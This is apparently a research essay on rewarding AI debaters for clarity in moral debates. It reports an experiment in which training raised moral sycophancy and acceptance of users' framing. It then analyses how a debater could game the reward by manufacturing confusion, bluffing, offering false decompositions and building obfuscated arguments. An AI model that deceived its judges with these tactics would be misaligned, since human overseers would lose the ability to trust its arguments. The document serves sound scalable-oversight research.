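Another option is to reward agreement. If careful people who hear the same arguments reach the same view, that might be evidence for that view. However, *In defence of obfuscation* reports the philosopher Ingmar Persson's view that disagreement in moral philosophy will probably increase, because philosophers keep drawing finer distinctions and modern life keeps giving them new problems. If he is right, rewarding agreement could discourage more careful thinking. Two people can also agree because the same debater misled them both.

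A better test of understanding may be whether people can predict their own judgments. A judge who understands why they oppose lying to a dying patient should be able to say in advance what they would think if the patient had asked directly, or had months left instead of days. The experimenter could later describe those cases in full and compare the judge's verdicts with the predictions, without needing to know which verdicts are morally right. But a judge who followed a crude rule, such as always sparing people distress, would predict their own verdicts almost perfectly without understanding the matter.

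Consistency is the easiest substitute to measure, because a program can present the same dilemma in two ways and check whether the verdict changes. Its weakness is similar to that of self-prediction, since someone who applies a crude rule will also be very consistent. The Google DeepMind experiment with dilemmas from novels shows how training can improve consistency alone.

### A model rewarded for arguing well

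De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues started from the idea that a model that argues better will also judge better. Their 156 dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model found 185 candidates and wrote each one in logical form, as a description of the situation and two duties. A logic solver accepted a dilemma only if the situation was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. For example, if a child is starving and there is no legal way to get food, one duty requires stealing bread and the other forbids it. The check removed dilemmas with an easy compromise, which the model could have used to avoid the conflict.

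The solver could confirm that two duties conflict, but not determine which matters more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues left that question to the arguments. They asked for an argument about each dilemma from each of five ethical frameworks, which gave 780 prompts. The frameworks were Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4, with 4.5 billion effective parameters.

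The model judged all 28 pairs among its eight arguments for each prompt, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call a presentation flip, the pair counted as a tie. The instructions listed fifteen aspects of argument quality, including clarity, but only the overall preference counted towards the reward. A penalty discouraged arguments longer than the others in their group. The model reasoned privately before each answer, and training adjusted only the answer.

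Before training, excluding ties and presentation flips, the judge agreed with people 55.0% of the time when their preference was slight, which is close to chance, and 93.3% of the time when it was strongest. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge is simply bad at recognising good arguments.

### Firmer verdicts, but no better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material it had not trained on: ambiguous moral scenarios, 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice, and 709 fables. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples of the behaviour they wanted in its prompt.

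| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Recognises that a scenario is ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both points of view | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
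| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

The trained model recognised ambiguity slightly more often than before, so its firmer verdicts didn't come from ignoring it. The model sided with both narrators about as often as before, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call moral sycophancy. The fall on the fables was probably not due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

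Accepting the user's framing means answering within the assumptions of the question. If someone asks how to stop their dying father from learning his prognosis, a reply that accepts the framing gives advice on keeping the secret, while another reply might ask whether he would want to know. The increase in this measure should be read with some caution because the model scored its own replies. A larger model scored the same replies and found that 54.3% accepted the framing before training and 58.6% after. Both scorers found an increase, but their percentages differ too much to be reliable estimates of how common acceptance is. Accepting a framing also isn't always a mistake, since some questions rest on good assumptions.

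Training made the model more consistent in its moral verdicts but less consistent as a judge of arguments. When it compared arguments that people had written, changing their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before. When the order didn't affect its preference, it agreed with people about as often as it had before training.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the quickest route to one, and that "the cheapest premise for a verdict is the one in the prompt". The results from the worked examples fit this. The examples made the untrained model even more direct and consistent, but it also accepted the user's framing far more often, in 81.4% of replies when four examples were picked at random. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody checked whether acceptance rose with decisiveness during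 training. The chosen examples also reduced sycophancy a good deal, so a decisive model doesn't have to be sycophantic.

### The spread of "must" and "should"

The model went through the dilemmas twice, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its earlier and later answers to the same prompts on 101 features of the writing. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. "Because", "though" and "even if" became less common and "thus" more common. In an early answer about state execution, the model gave a reason for its claim, writing that a person has unconditional worth because they are a rational agent. In a later answer to the same dilemma, it told the reader what to do, writing that "we must move beyond sentimentality".

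The increase in "must" and "should" was among the largest changes, at about one standard deviation. Most of it came from longer answers, which grew from an average of 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it couldn't stop all eight from growing together. After allowing for length, an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation remained. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so the model's wording had not simply become more dogmatic.

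To find out whether the reward was responsible, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the eight answers to each prompt and checked which features went with higher rewards. The association was strongest for "must" and "should", but many other features showed it too. Half of the features that changed in the same direction in all their training runs were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of those had moved in the direction that went with higher rewards. The language also spread when the model trained on dilemmas that another model had made up, which suggests that it didn't come from nineteenth-century novels. It appeared under all five moral frameworks, so it didn't come from one moral theory either. Specifically Kantian vocabulary became less common under the Kantian prompts.

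This is good evidence, but not proof, that the reward selected the style. Answers with more "musts" may also have been better argued, and the judge may have been rewarding the argument. An experimenter could test this by changing only those words and checking whether the judge still preferred the answers. Some features, including bullet points, spread even though answers with them tended to get slightly lower rewards. The judge also gave separate preferences for logic, rhetoric and how well an argument helped settle the issue. The overall reward matched preferences about settling the issue most closely and those about rhetoric least. The judge's stated preferences therefore suggest that it was not mainly rewarding persuasive style, although the model did learn a style.

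### How far the result applies to clarity

The experiment didn't test Nguyen's claim about stopping, because no person read the trained model's arguments and reported whether they felt clear. It also didn't test a clarification reward. Clarity was one of fifteen aspects of quality in the judge's instructions, where it meant little more than unambiguous language that kept to the topic. It was also among the aspects that the reward followed least. The model wasn't looking for cruxes, and it had no opponent and no separate judge to convince. A judge that rewarded clarity alone might favour a different style, perhaps one with more reasons and fewer instructions.

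The experiment was also small. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one size of model, once in each of three versions. In one version, training could also change the model's private reasoning, and another used the invented dilemmas. Both improved consistency about as much as the main version but were somewhat more sycophantic, so the improvement doesn't depend on either choice. But in every version the judge was the model itself, which changed as it trained. A fixed or larger judge might have selected something else.

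## Creating confusion in order to resolve it

Manufactured confusion is confusion that a debater introduces in order to be rewarded for removing it. Suppose a doctor plans to tell a dying patient that they are recovering, and two debaters argue over whether this is permissible. The judge rates the clarity of the question at 5 out of 10. One debater then objects that nobody can answer without knowing what a lie is, and lists five senses of the word: saying something false, saying something one believes to be false, misleading people with a true statement, keeping silent, and breaking a promise to inform. The judge's rating drops to 3. On its next turn, the debater explains that the doctor means to say something false, knows that it is false and wants the patient to believe it, so this is a lie in the ordinary sense and the list doesn't matter. The judge is relieved and raises the rating to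 7.

The debater has settled a question nobody was asking. If the reward counts only the rise from 3 to 7, the debater earns more than it would have by helping the judge directly. No study has reported a trained debater doing this. We expect it mostly because of arithmetic and some theorems about prediction markets, with a little support from agents trained for other tasks.

### Confusion worth raising

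An honest debater might say almost the same thing. Suppose the question had only been whether the doctor may "lie", and one side took that to mean making a false statement while the other took it to mean staying silent. A debater who pointed this out might also lower the judge's rating to 3. But in this case the two sides had already misunderstood each other, and the judge hadn't noticed.

One way to tell the cases apart is to check whether anyone was using the word in two ways before the debater raised the matter. Another is to check whether the verdict depends on which sense people adopt. A judge might forbid the false statement and allow the silence, so the distinction matters when the question is vague, but not when everyone already knows what the doctor will say. Neither check depends on the debater's intent, which helps because some people draw unnecessary distinctions sincerely.

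Confusion can also be useful when the debater never clears it up. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a boy to double the area of a square with sides two feet long. The boy confidently doubles the sides, which gives four times the area. He then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet instead of eight, and admits that he doesn't know. He is less certain than when he started, but he has ruled out two wrong answers. Socrates then leads him to the right one. The *Euthyphro*, a dialogue about what piety is, ends without an answer.

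A debate about the doctor could go the same way. A judge might begin with a clarity rating of 8, sure that sparing people distress is always kind, and end at 4 after a debater asks whether the judge would want their own doctor to do the same. If the judge can now say which consideration makes them hesitate, they have learned something even though their rating fell. The judge learns nothing comparable from the five senses of "lie", and would understand the case just as well without the list and its resolution.

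### What the detour earns

The table shows what a debater earns from several sequences of ratings when no one else speaks in between. One scheme gives the debater a point for each point the rating rises and deducts nothing when it falls. The other also deducts a point for each point the rating falls.

| Judge's ratings | Only rises count | Falls count too |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 7 | 4 | 2 |
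| 5, 3, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 8, 4, 6 | 2 | −2 |

When only rises in the judge's rating count, a debater can earn 2 points by confusing the judge and then restoring their original understanding, and can repeat this as often as the number of turns allows. A designer probably wouldn't choose to ignore falls, but could easily do so by accident. A bonus for every ambiguity a debater resolves has this effect, because it also rewards resolving ambiguities the debater created. So does taking the first rating after the opening statements, when a debater has already had a chance to confuse the judge.

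Similar mistakes are well known in reinforcement learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball, and can collect so many bonuses that they outweigh the reward for scoring goals. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report a real case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest. A debater that alternately confused and clarified would be exploiting the same flaw if it were rewarded for clarifying but not penalised for confusing.

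### Charging for falls

Once falls count too, the ratings in the middle of the debate cancel out. If the judge's ratings are c₀, c₁, and so on up to cₙ, the debater earns

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀.

Each intermediate rating is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last ratings affect the total (a telescoping sum). A debater who takes the judge from 5 to 3 to 7 therefore earns the same 2 points as one who takes the judge straight from 5 to 7.

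Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result about reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. The agent already has a task with its own reward, such as reaching a goal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent a bonus for moving from s to a new state s′:

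F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, the number (at most 1) by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. When γ is 1, the bonus equals the change in potential, so a fall subtracts as much as an equal rise adds. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other added reward may make a worse behaviour best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

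Klassen (2016) gives a short proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. With the bonus, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, the best action doesn't change.

Klassen also works through a small version of the bicycle problem. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary move and earns 100 for the last move into the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and an agent that keeps doing it can eventually earn more than an agent that rides to the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, the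 agent loses an extra 3 points when it moves back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

The judge's clarity rating can serve as the potential, but the theorem guarantees less here than it does for the bicycle. In a task that ends, the proof requires the final potential to be the same however the agent behaves. The bonus then adds the same total to every course of action, so only the task reward determines which is best. A moral debate has no task reward. If the experimenter fixed the final potential at zero, every debater who started with a judge's rating of 5 would earn −5, and training could not favor one way of debating over another. The final rating therefore has to stay in the reward. Subtracting points when the rating falls stops a debater from gaining by lowering it and raising it again, but a debater can still earn points by ending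 on an explanation that only seems clear.

Confusing the judge first might also change the judge's final rating. An ordinary explanation may come as such a relief after confusion that the judge rates it 7, when the same explanation given at the start would have earned a 6. The debater would then earn 2 points by confusing the judge first and 1 by explaining directly, even if the reward also counts falls in the rating. Nobody has tested whether debates have this effect on judges, but an experimenter could easily do so by giving two groups the same explanation and confusing only one group beforehand.

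### When someone else speaks in between

With one debater, the gains and losses cancel because that debater causes every change and gains or loses the points for it. With two debaters, each is scored on only some of the changes, so their gains and losses may not cancel.

Suppose the question has a known answer, and each debater earns the increase it causes in the judge's log-probability for that answer, this time in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A debater who raises the judge's probability directly from 0.5 to 0.9 earns ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. A debater who first misleads the judge, lowering the probability to 0.2, loses 0.92 nats and then gains 1.50 by raising it to 0.9, for the same total of 0.59.

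Suppose an opponent speaks in between, believes the misleading argument and lowers the judge's probability further, to 0.1. The first debater's last move, from 0.1 to 0.9, then earns 2.20 nats instead of 1.50, and its total rises to 1.28. The opponent loses 0.69 nats, exactly what the bluff added to the first debater's total. Together the two debaters still earn 0.59, because the sum of their rewards telescopes as before.

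The bluff is risky because an opponent who sees through it can move the judge from 0.2 to 0.9 and earn the 1.50 nats, leaving the first debater with a loss of 0.92. If the opponent always either does this or falls for the bluff, bluffing earns more than honesty on average only when the opponent falls for it more than 68% of the time.

With clarity ratings, a debater can gain from confusion it caused even if its opponent makes no mistake. For example, its opening could use "autonomy" sometimes for the patient's right to decide and sometimes for the patient's ability to do so. The judge doesn't notice, and the rating stays at 5. When the opponent answers the argument about rights, the judge loses track and the rating falls to 3. The first debater then explains the two meanings and raises the rating to 7. It earns 4 points and the opponent loses 2, although the first debater caused the confusion.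 To penalize the right debater, the experimenter would have to know who caused each fall, and the order of the turns doesn't show that.

### Bluffing in prediction markets

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in prediction markets, where traders bet on events such as whether a product will launch on time. In a market scoring rule, traders take turns changing a shared probability. Once the outcome is known, each trader is paid the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. With a logarithmic score, this matches the reward in the debate above. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes.

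A trader with only one turn does best to be truthful. If the trader has a second turn, whether truthfulness is still best depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen and colleagues study a game in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and extend the results to more traders and turns. They look for equilibria, in which no trader could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

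In one kind of market, the truth is already fixed and each trader has a separate clue to it. For example, a factory has made a batch of products from good or poor materials, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Once you know the quality of the materials, learning whether one customer's product broke doesn't help you predict whether another's did. Chen and colleagues call such information conditionally independent. They prove that the only equilibrium is then for traders to be truthful immediately, provided that every clue is informative and different clues lead to different beliefs. This is because Alice and Bob split a fixed expected profit, and Bob's share is smallest when Alice has revealed everything she knows, so she earns most by being truthful.

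In the other kind, the pieces of information are independent and together determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. Bob's expected profit is smallest when Alice has revealed nothing, because his information is worth more in combination with hers. If anyone trades more than once, and each trader's information always makes some difference to the right probability, truthfulness is not an equilibrium. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

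*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, illustrates bluffing with two coins. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and they bet on whether both landed heads. With fair coins, the probability starts at 25%. If Alice sees tails, she knows the answer is no, but she can bluff by raising the probability to 50%, as if she had seen heads. If Bob sees heads and trusts her, he raises it to 100%. Alice then moves it to zero and makes an unlimited profit, because the logarithmic score puts no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong.

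A more careful Bob would not trust her completely. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a simpler version in which Alice can only be truthful or act as if she had heads. By their formula, with fair coins she chooses the truthful strategy two-thirds of the time, and Bob goes no higher than 75%. When Alice has tails and bluffs, she loses 0.41 nats at first and has an even chance of gaining 1.39 later, for an average net gain of 0.29 nats, the same as she would get by being truthful. Bluffing can therefore continue even when everyone expects some of it.

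The coins are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. Knowing one is worth 0.22 nats on average, and knowing both is worth more than twice as much, at 0.56. Moral considerations may often combine this way. Whether the patient asked for the truth might matter a lot if they can still make decisions, and hardly at all if they can't. If each debater knew only one of those facts, the debate would resemble the market that encourages bluffing. But two debaters built from the same model probably know much the same things. Chen and colleagues point out that traders who all have the same information should reveal it at once, before someone else does.

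A debater might also withhold a clarification instead of creating confusion. Chen and colleagues find that traders can gain by withholding information in another type of market, where those who backed the right outcome share the money. If Alice believes an outcome is 80% likely and expects a perfectly informed trader to follow her, her best move is to raise the market's probability from 50% to only 64%. If she is less than about 71% confident, she does best not to trade. A debater could similarly withhold the ordinary definition of a lie until explaining it would earn more.

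All of these results concern ideal traders who calculate perfectly. When researchers tried to manipulate real or experimental markets, some managed to distort prices and others failed to. However, those markets matched buyers with sellers instead of using a scoring rule.

### Discounting later gains

Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami proposed discouraging bluffing by making later trades less attractive. In *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008), a University of Michigan news release, they describe this as charging people to change their bets. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, every gain or loss shrinks by a constant factor δ with each turn.

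If δ is 0.8, the debater who bluffed the judge down to 0.2 still loses the full 0.92 nats, because it bluffed on the opening turn. Its gain of 2.20 nats comes two turns later, so it shrinks to 1.41. The bluff now earns 0.49 nats even when the opponent falls for it, less than the 0.59 the debater would have earned by going straight to 0.9. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two traders with independent information, discounting makes the market approach the right probability exponentially fast in any equilibrium. Some bluffing can remain, and the guaranteed speed is lower when the traders' information is more strongly complementary.

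Discounting also works on clarity ratings. A debater who lowers the rating from 5 to 3 and then raises it to 7 earns 1.2 points instead of 2. But an honest debater who causes the same changes by exposing a real ambiguity and then resolving it also earns 1.2. Discounting also gives less credit for useful explanations that come late, as they often do, because a debater can't answer a misunderstanding until the judge reveals it. Since early gains count for more than later losses, a debater could raise the rating from 5 to 7 with a misleading simplification, have it fall back to 5 on the next turn, and still keep 0.4 points.

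### When no outcome arrives

A moral debate has no outcome that could settle the bets, but the arithmetic still holds because it applies to any number the experimenter records after each turn. One debater's own gains and losses cancel, but a debater can still profit when somebody else lowers the rating in between.

The theorems about truthful trading don't carry over to moral debate, because they depend on the last move being truthful. Alice reveals what she knows on her last move because the outcome will soon show whether she was right, and everyone else's strategy follows from that. The last speaker in a moral debate gets the most reward by leaving the judge with whatever seems clearest. Bluffing is also less harmful in the market, because Alice has to correct her own deception to collect the profit, so the final probability in the three-turn game is accurate. A debater who has confused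 the judge about lying can collect the reward by replacing the confusion with another mistake, as long as the judge finds it convincing.

The experimenter could reward the debaters as if the judge's final verdict were true. A debater with the last word could then earn 0.59 nats by moving the judge from 50% to 90% confidence in either side, and it would also be rewarded for its earlier bluffs if it chose the side they favoured. This would bring back a reward for winning, except that the debater could wait to see which side was easier to win.

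### A supply of fresh uncertainty

If a debater is rewarded for any uncertainty it removes, it doesn't need to confuse the judge about the main question. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) discusses agents that have no other task and are rewarded for learning about their surroundings. Such an agent could throw a fair die forever and learn nothing useful. Before each throw, it doesn't know which of the six faces will come up, so seeing the result yields ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information.

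A debater could mention that the doctor in its example trained at one of six hospitals, let the judge wonder which, and then name the hospital. The judge would gain 1.79 nats of information about something irrelevant. Penalizing new uncertainty would cancel the gain, but only if the experimenter records the 1.79-nat increase in uncertainty when the question arises as well as the decrease when the debater answers it. The judge had no doubt about hospitals before the debater mentioned them, so a scheme that starts measuring each question when someone raises it would miss the increase.

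Belikov describes similar failures for other rewards. Agents that seek surprises can get stuck watching random noise. An agent rewarded for having a visible and predictable effect on the world might fill a notebook with random symbols. Two such agents could both earn the maximum reward by exchanging arbitrary messages and giving predictable replies. These are worked examples, not experiments. A similar result did occur in real training, where InfoPO's models learned to ask vague questions when trained without its gate.

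Some designers hoped that rewarding information gain instead of surprise would solve the problem of noise. An agent watching random static is constantly surprised but learns nothing about the state of the world. But an agent can still gain information by repeatedly rolling a die, because the face it shows is part of the state of the world. Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the problem by itself and suggests limits in the environment, such as actions that use energy the agent has to replace. A fixed number of turns limits debaters similarly. If confusing the judge and clearing up the confusion each took a turn, a debater with eight turns could do both at most four times.

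If the reward depended only on the judge's verdict on the main question, the debater would gain nothing by discussing the hospitals unless they affected that verdict. But the debater could claim that they do, perhaps because some hospitals teach doctors to lie in these cases, and so move the verdict back and forth.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to take a baseline rating before anyone speaks and keep the question the same throughout. A debater then can't gain by confusing the judge in its opening statement. If the experimenter also rewards each debater for the whole change from the baseline to the final rating, a debater can't gain by misleading its opponent, because whatever lowers the opponent's reward lowers its own. But a debater who contributed nothing would get the same reward as one who found the important distinction, and both would benefit from a high final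 rating.

A baseline also measures how clear the question seems to someone who hasn't thought about it much, when hard questions can seem easy. If a judge begins at 8 and an honest debater shows that the question is harder than it looked, the rating may fall to 4, and the debater loses 4 points. Even if later discussion raises the rating to 6, the debater has still lost 2. Penalizing falls in the rating has the same effect, since both remedies give a single debater the same total score. Like the entropy score, either remedy would train debaters to leave a judge's mistaken confidence alone.

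One way around this is to ask the judge after the debate how clear the question really was to them at the start. A judge who first gave an 8 might now say it should have been a 3, so a final rating of 5 would count as a gain of 2 and the Socratic debater would be rewarded. But this would also give debaters a reason to persuade judges that they had been confused when they hadn't, and the list of five senses could do this very well. Hindsight bias would also distort the judge's answers.

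A better check is to compare the main judge with a similar judge who considers the same question for the same length of time without reading the debate. The debater earns the difference between their final ratings. If the main judge ends at 7 and the comparison judge at 6, the debater earns 1 point. Because only the final ratings count, the debater earns nothing for confusing the main judge and then restoring the understanding they would have had anyway.

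This requires many more judges, because people use rating scales differently. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two judges' ratings has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is probably larger than the effect of most debates. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of half a point, the experimenter would need 32 judges in each group. AI judges would be cheaper, but copies of one model may share a misunderstanding.

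The comparison judge doesn't solve the problem of easy-looking questions if both judges only report how clear things seem, because a judge who has not heard the difficulty may still answer 8. The comparison works better if both judges take a test of what each debater would say about new cases. The judge who answered 4 might then do better than the one who answered 8. The test has to avoid terms that a debater invented, such as the five senses of "lie", because the main judge would know more about them.

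The experimenter could find out which debater helped by giving the comparison judge the debate with one debater's turns removed, much as InfoPO removes a user's reply to see whether it made a difference. The experimenter would have to remove all of that debater's turns, because removing only the resolution would leave the confusion in place and make the resolution look valuable. But the opponent's replies might then make little sense, and the debater would get credit because removing its turns caused confusion. The experimenter could avoid this by running a new debate without that debater, but would then need an extra debate for every reward.

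## Tidy decompositions that are false

A debater can appear to help without first confusing the judge, by dividing an already hard question into parts the judge can answer and leaving out whatever made it hard. In the debate about lying to the dying patient, for example, a debater might say that the answer depends only on harm, consent and trust, and that the judge only has to answer a question about each and add up the results. The judge could answer all three correctly and still reach an unjustified verdict on the full question.

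### What makes a decomposition false

A decomposition consists of a list of subquestions and a rule for turning their answers into an answer to the main question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a formal definition. In simplified form, if z₁, …, z_q are the correct answers to the q subquestions of a question x, and M is the rule, then

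M(x, z₁, …, z_q) = the correct answer to x.

For example, to check a proof of 1,024 steps, a person can ask whether the first half is correct and whether the second half is. The rule for combining the answers is "and", because the proof is correct only if both halves are. Each half can be split the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting only single steps remain, which a person can check.

A decomposition is false when correct answers to the parts give a wrong answer to the whole. This can happen in at least four ways. Suppose a couple with £1,000 to spend on a holiday find a flight for £600 and a hotel for £300, and conclude that they can afford to go.

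- A part may be missing, such as £200 for food.
- A term may change its meaning. If the price of the flight is per person and the price of the hotel is for both of them, the holiday costs £1,500.
- The parts may interact. Perhaps the cheap flight leaves only on Wednesdays and the hotel's rate is only for guests who arrive on a Friday.
- The rule may be wrong. If the flight cost £700 and the hotel £500, the couple could make the mistake of comparing each price with £1,000 instead of adding them.

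The couple have every figure right in all four cases, so checking the figures again won't help them.

Honest people leave things out too. If the couple ignore a £15 bus fare, their total is still well below £1,000 and their conclusion stands. If the flight and hotel had come to £990, the same omission would have misled them. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on how close the decision is. It helps if the debater says what it has left out, because the judge can then add the missing part back and check whether the answer changes.

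### Human debates about physics

People have argued this way in debate experiments. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. The debates were about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Both debaters understood the problem well. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means. The judge didn't know the subject and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide who was right.

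The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, which would show that honesty had a clear and systematic advantage. A smaller improvement over guessing might have shown only that debate helps a little. Their early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, were not reliable even when intelligent and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject.

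Barnes and colleagues also found that the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. For the ice cube, the debater might argue that ice takes up less room once it melts, that the bubble was taking up room too, and that its air escapes. These claims are all true and suggest that the water level falls, but they omit that part of the cube was above the water to begin with. The cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, so the level stays the same.

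The honest debater seemed to do worse when they only attacked the other side's breakdown than when they presented their own argument, so the team had both debaters present their arguments at the same time and then object to each other's. The team doesn't report how often false breakdowns occurred or how often they succeeded. Because one debater was assigned to be dishonest, the debates show that people can mislead a judge this way, but not that a reward would teach a model to do it.

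### Five primes up to ten

The later debates had a stricter structure. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters. The opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered a single disputed claim. This repeated until the judge could settle the debate by deciding a very narrow question. The structure made it harder to change the subject, but the short claims left little room to define terms.

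Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Both claims sound right, and three plus two is five. But "between" may or may not include the numbers at either end, so the debater can count 5 twice.

| What "between" includes | Three between 0 and 5? | Two between 5 and 10? | Can the judge add the two counts? |
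|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Only the upper end | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end | No (2, 3) | Yes (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither end | No (2, 3) | No (7) | No, 5 is missing |

No single meaning makes the whole argument work, but the debater can use one meaning when the opponent disputes the counts and another when the opponent disputes the addition.

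This is harder to see in a real argument. In one of the physics debates, a debater said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The honest debater tried to explain this within the character limit, but such explanations didn't work reliably. The judges also couldn't simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

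### Questioning a copy of the debater

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the experimenter saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the defence.

In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. This commits the opponent to the second row of the table, so the honest debater can attack the claim that there are two such primes. If the copy had included both ends, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. The honest debater can also ask several copies the same question, so an opponent with no fixed meaning in mind risks contradicting itself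 in front of the judge.

Because people can't be copied as easily as language models, the team suggested giving each debater in a human debate a partner who leaves the room and later answers questions after reading only the debate up to the disputed statement. They had not tested this version when they described it. They thought cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but that a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

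Cross-examination has further limits on moral questions. A debater who says that a lie would "harm" the patient may not have decided whether a false belief counts as harm when it causes no distress, so its copies could disagree even though they had tried to be honest. Cross-examination also catches only terms whose meaning shifts, so it misses a debater that always leaves out the patient's right to the truth.

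### Debating whether the parts support the whole

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on the experiments that followed and describe arguments in which every claim is correct but the overall implication is misleading. The rules required the honest debater to dispute one of the claims, but none of them was wrong. Their solution, called meta-debate, adds a question to every round about which answer is better given the claims both sides have made. The honest debater can then accept everything said about the melting ice and argue only that it doesn't show that the level falls.

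This remedy deals most directly with missing parts and wrong rules, but it gives the judge back some of the work that the decomposition was supposed to remove. To decide whether the claims about the ice support the conclusion, the judge needs to understand why a floating object displaces its own weight. A debater could also break down the additional question misleadingly, and the honest debater would have to object again.

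In physics, the judge can hope to reach something simple eventually. But in the debate about the dying patient, both sides might agree about the distress, the patient's wishes and the effect on other patients, and still disagree about whether these facts make the lie permissible. That additional question would then contain the whole moral disagreement. Meta-debate would still have helped by showing the judge that answering the other questions had not resolved it.

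### Errors that neither side can find

Even if the rule is right, a debater can hide a false part among so many other parts that nobody can find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal the two primes, which nobody knew when Barnes and Christiano wrote.

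The question is whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says yes, and gives the test's result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no. It picks a number X and argues that no factors are smaller than X and none are larger. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides the range again, and the honest debater still can't point to the error. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step must be wrong though it can't say which.

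A judge might notice that these two arguments look very different, and Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. But they give a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends both claims in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one error, so a judge who checks a claim at random will find it about once in a thousand tries. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

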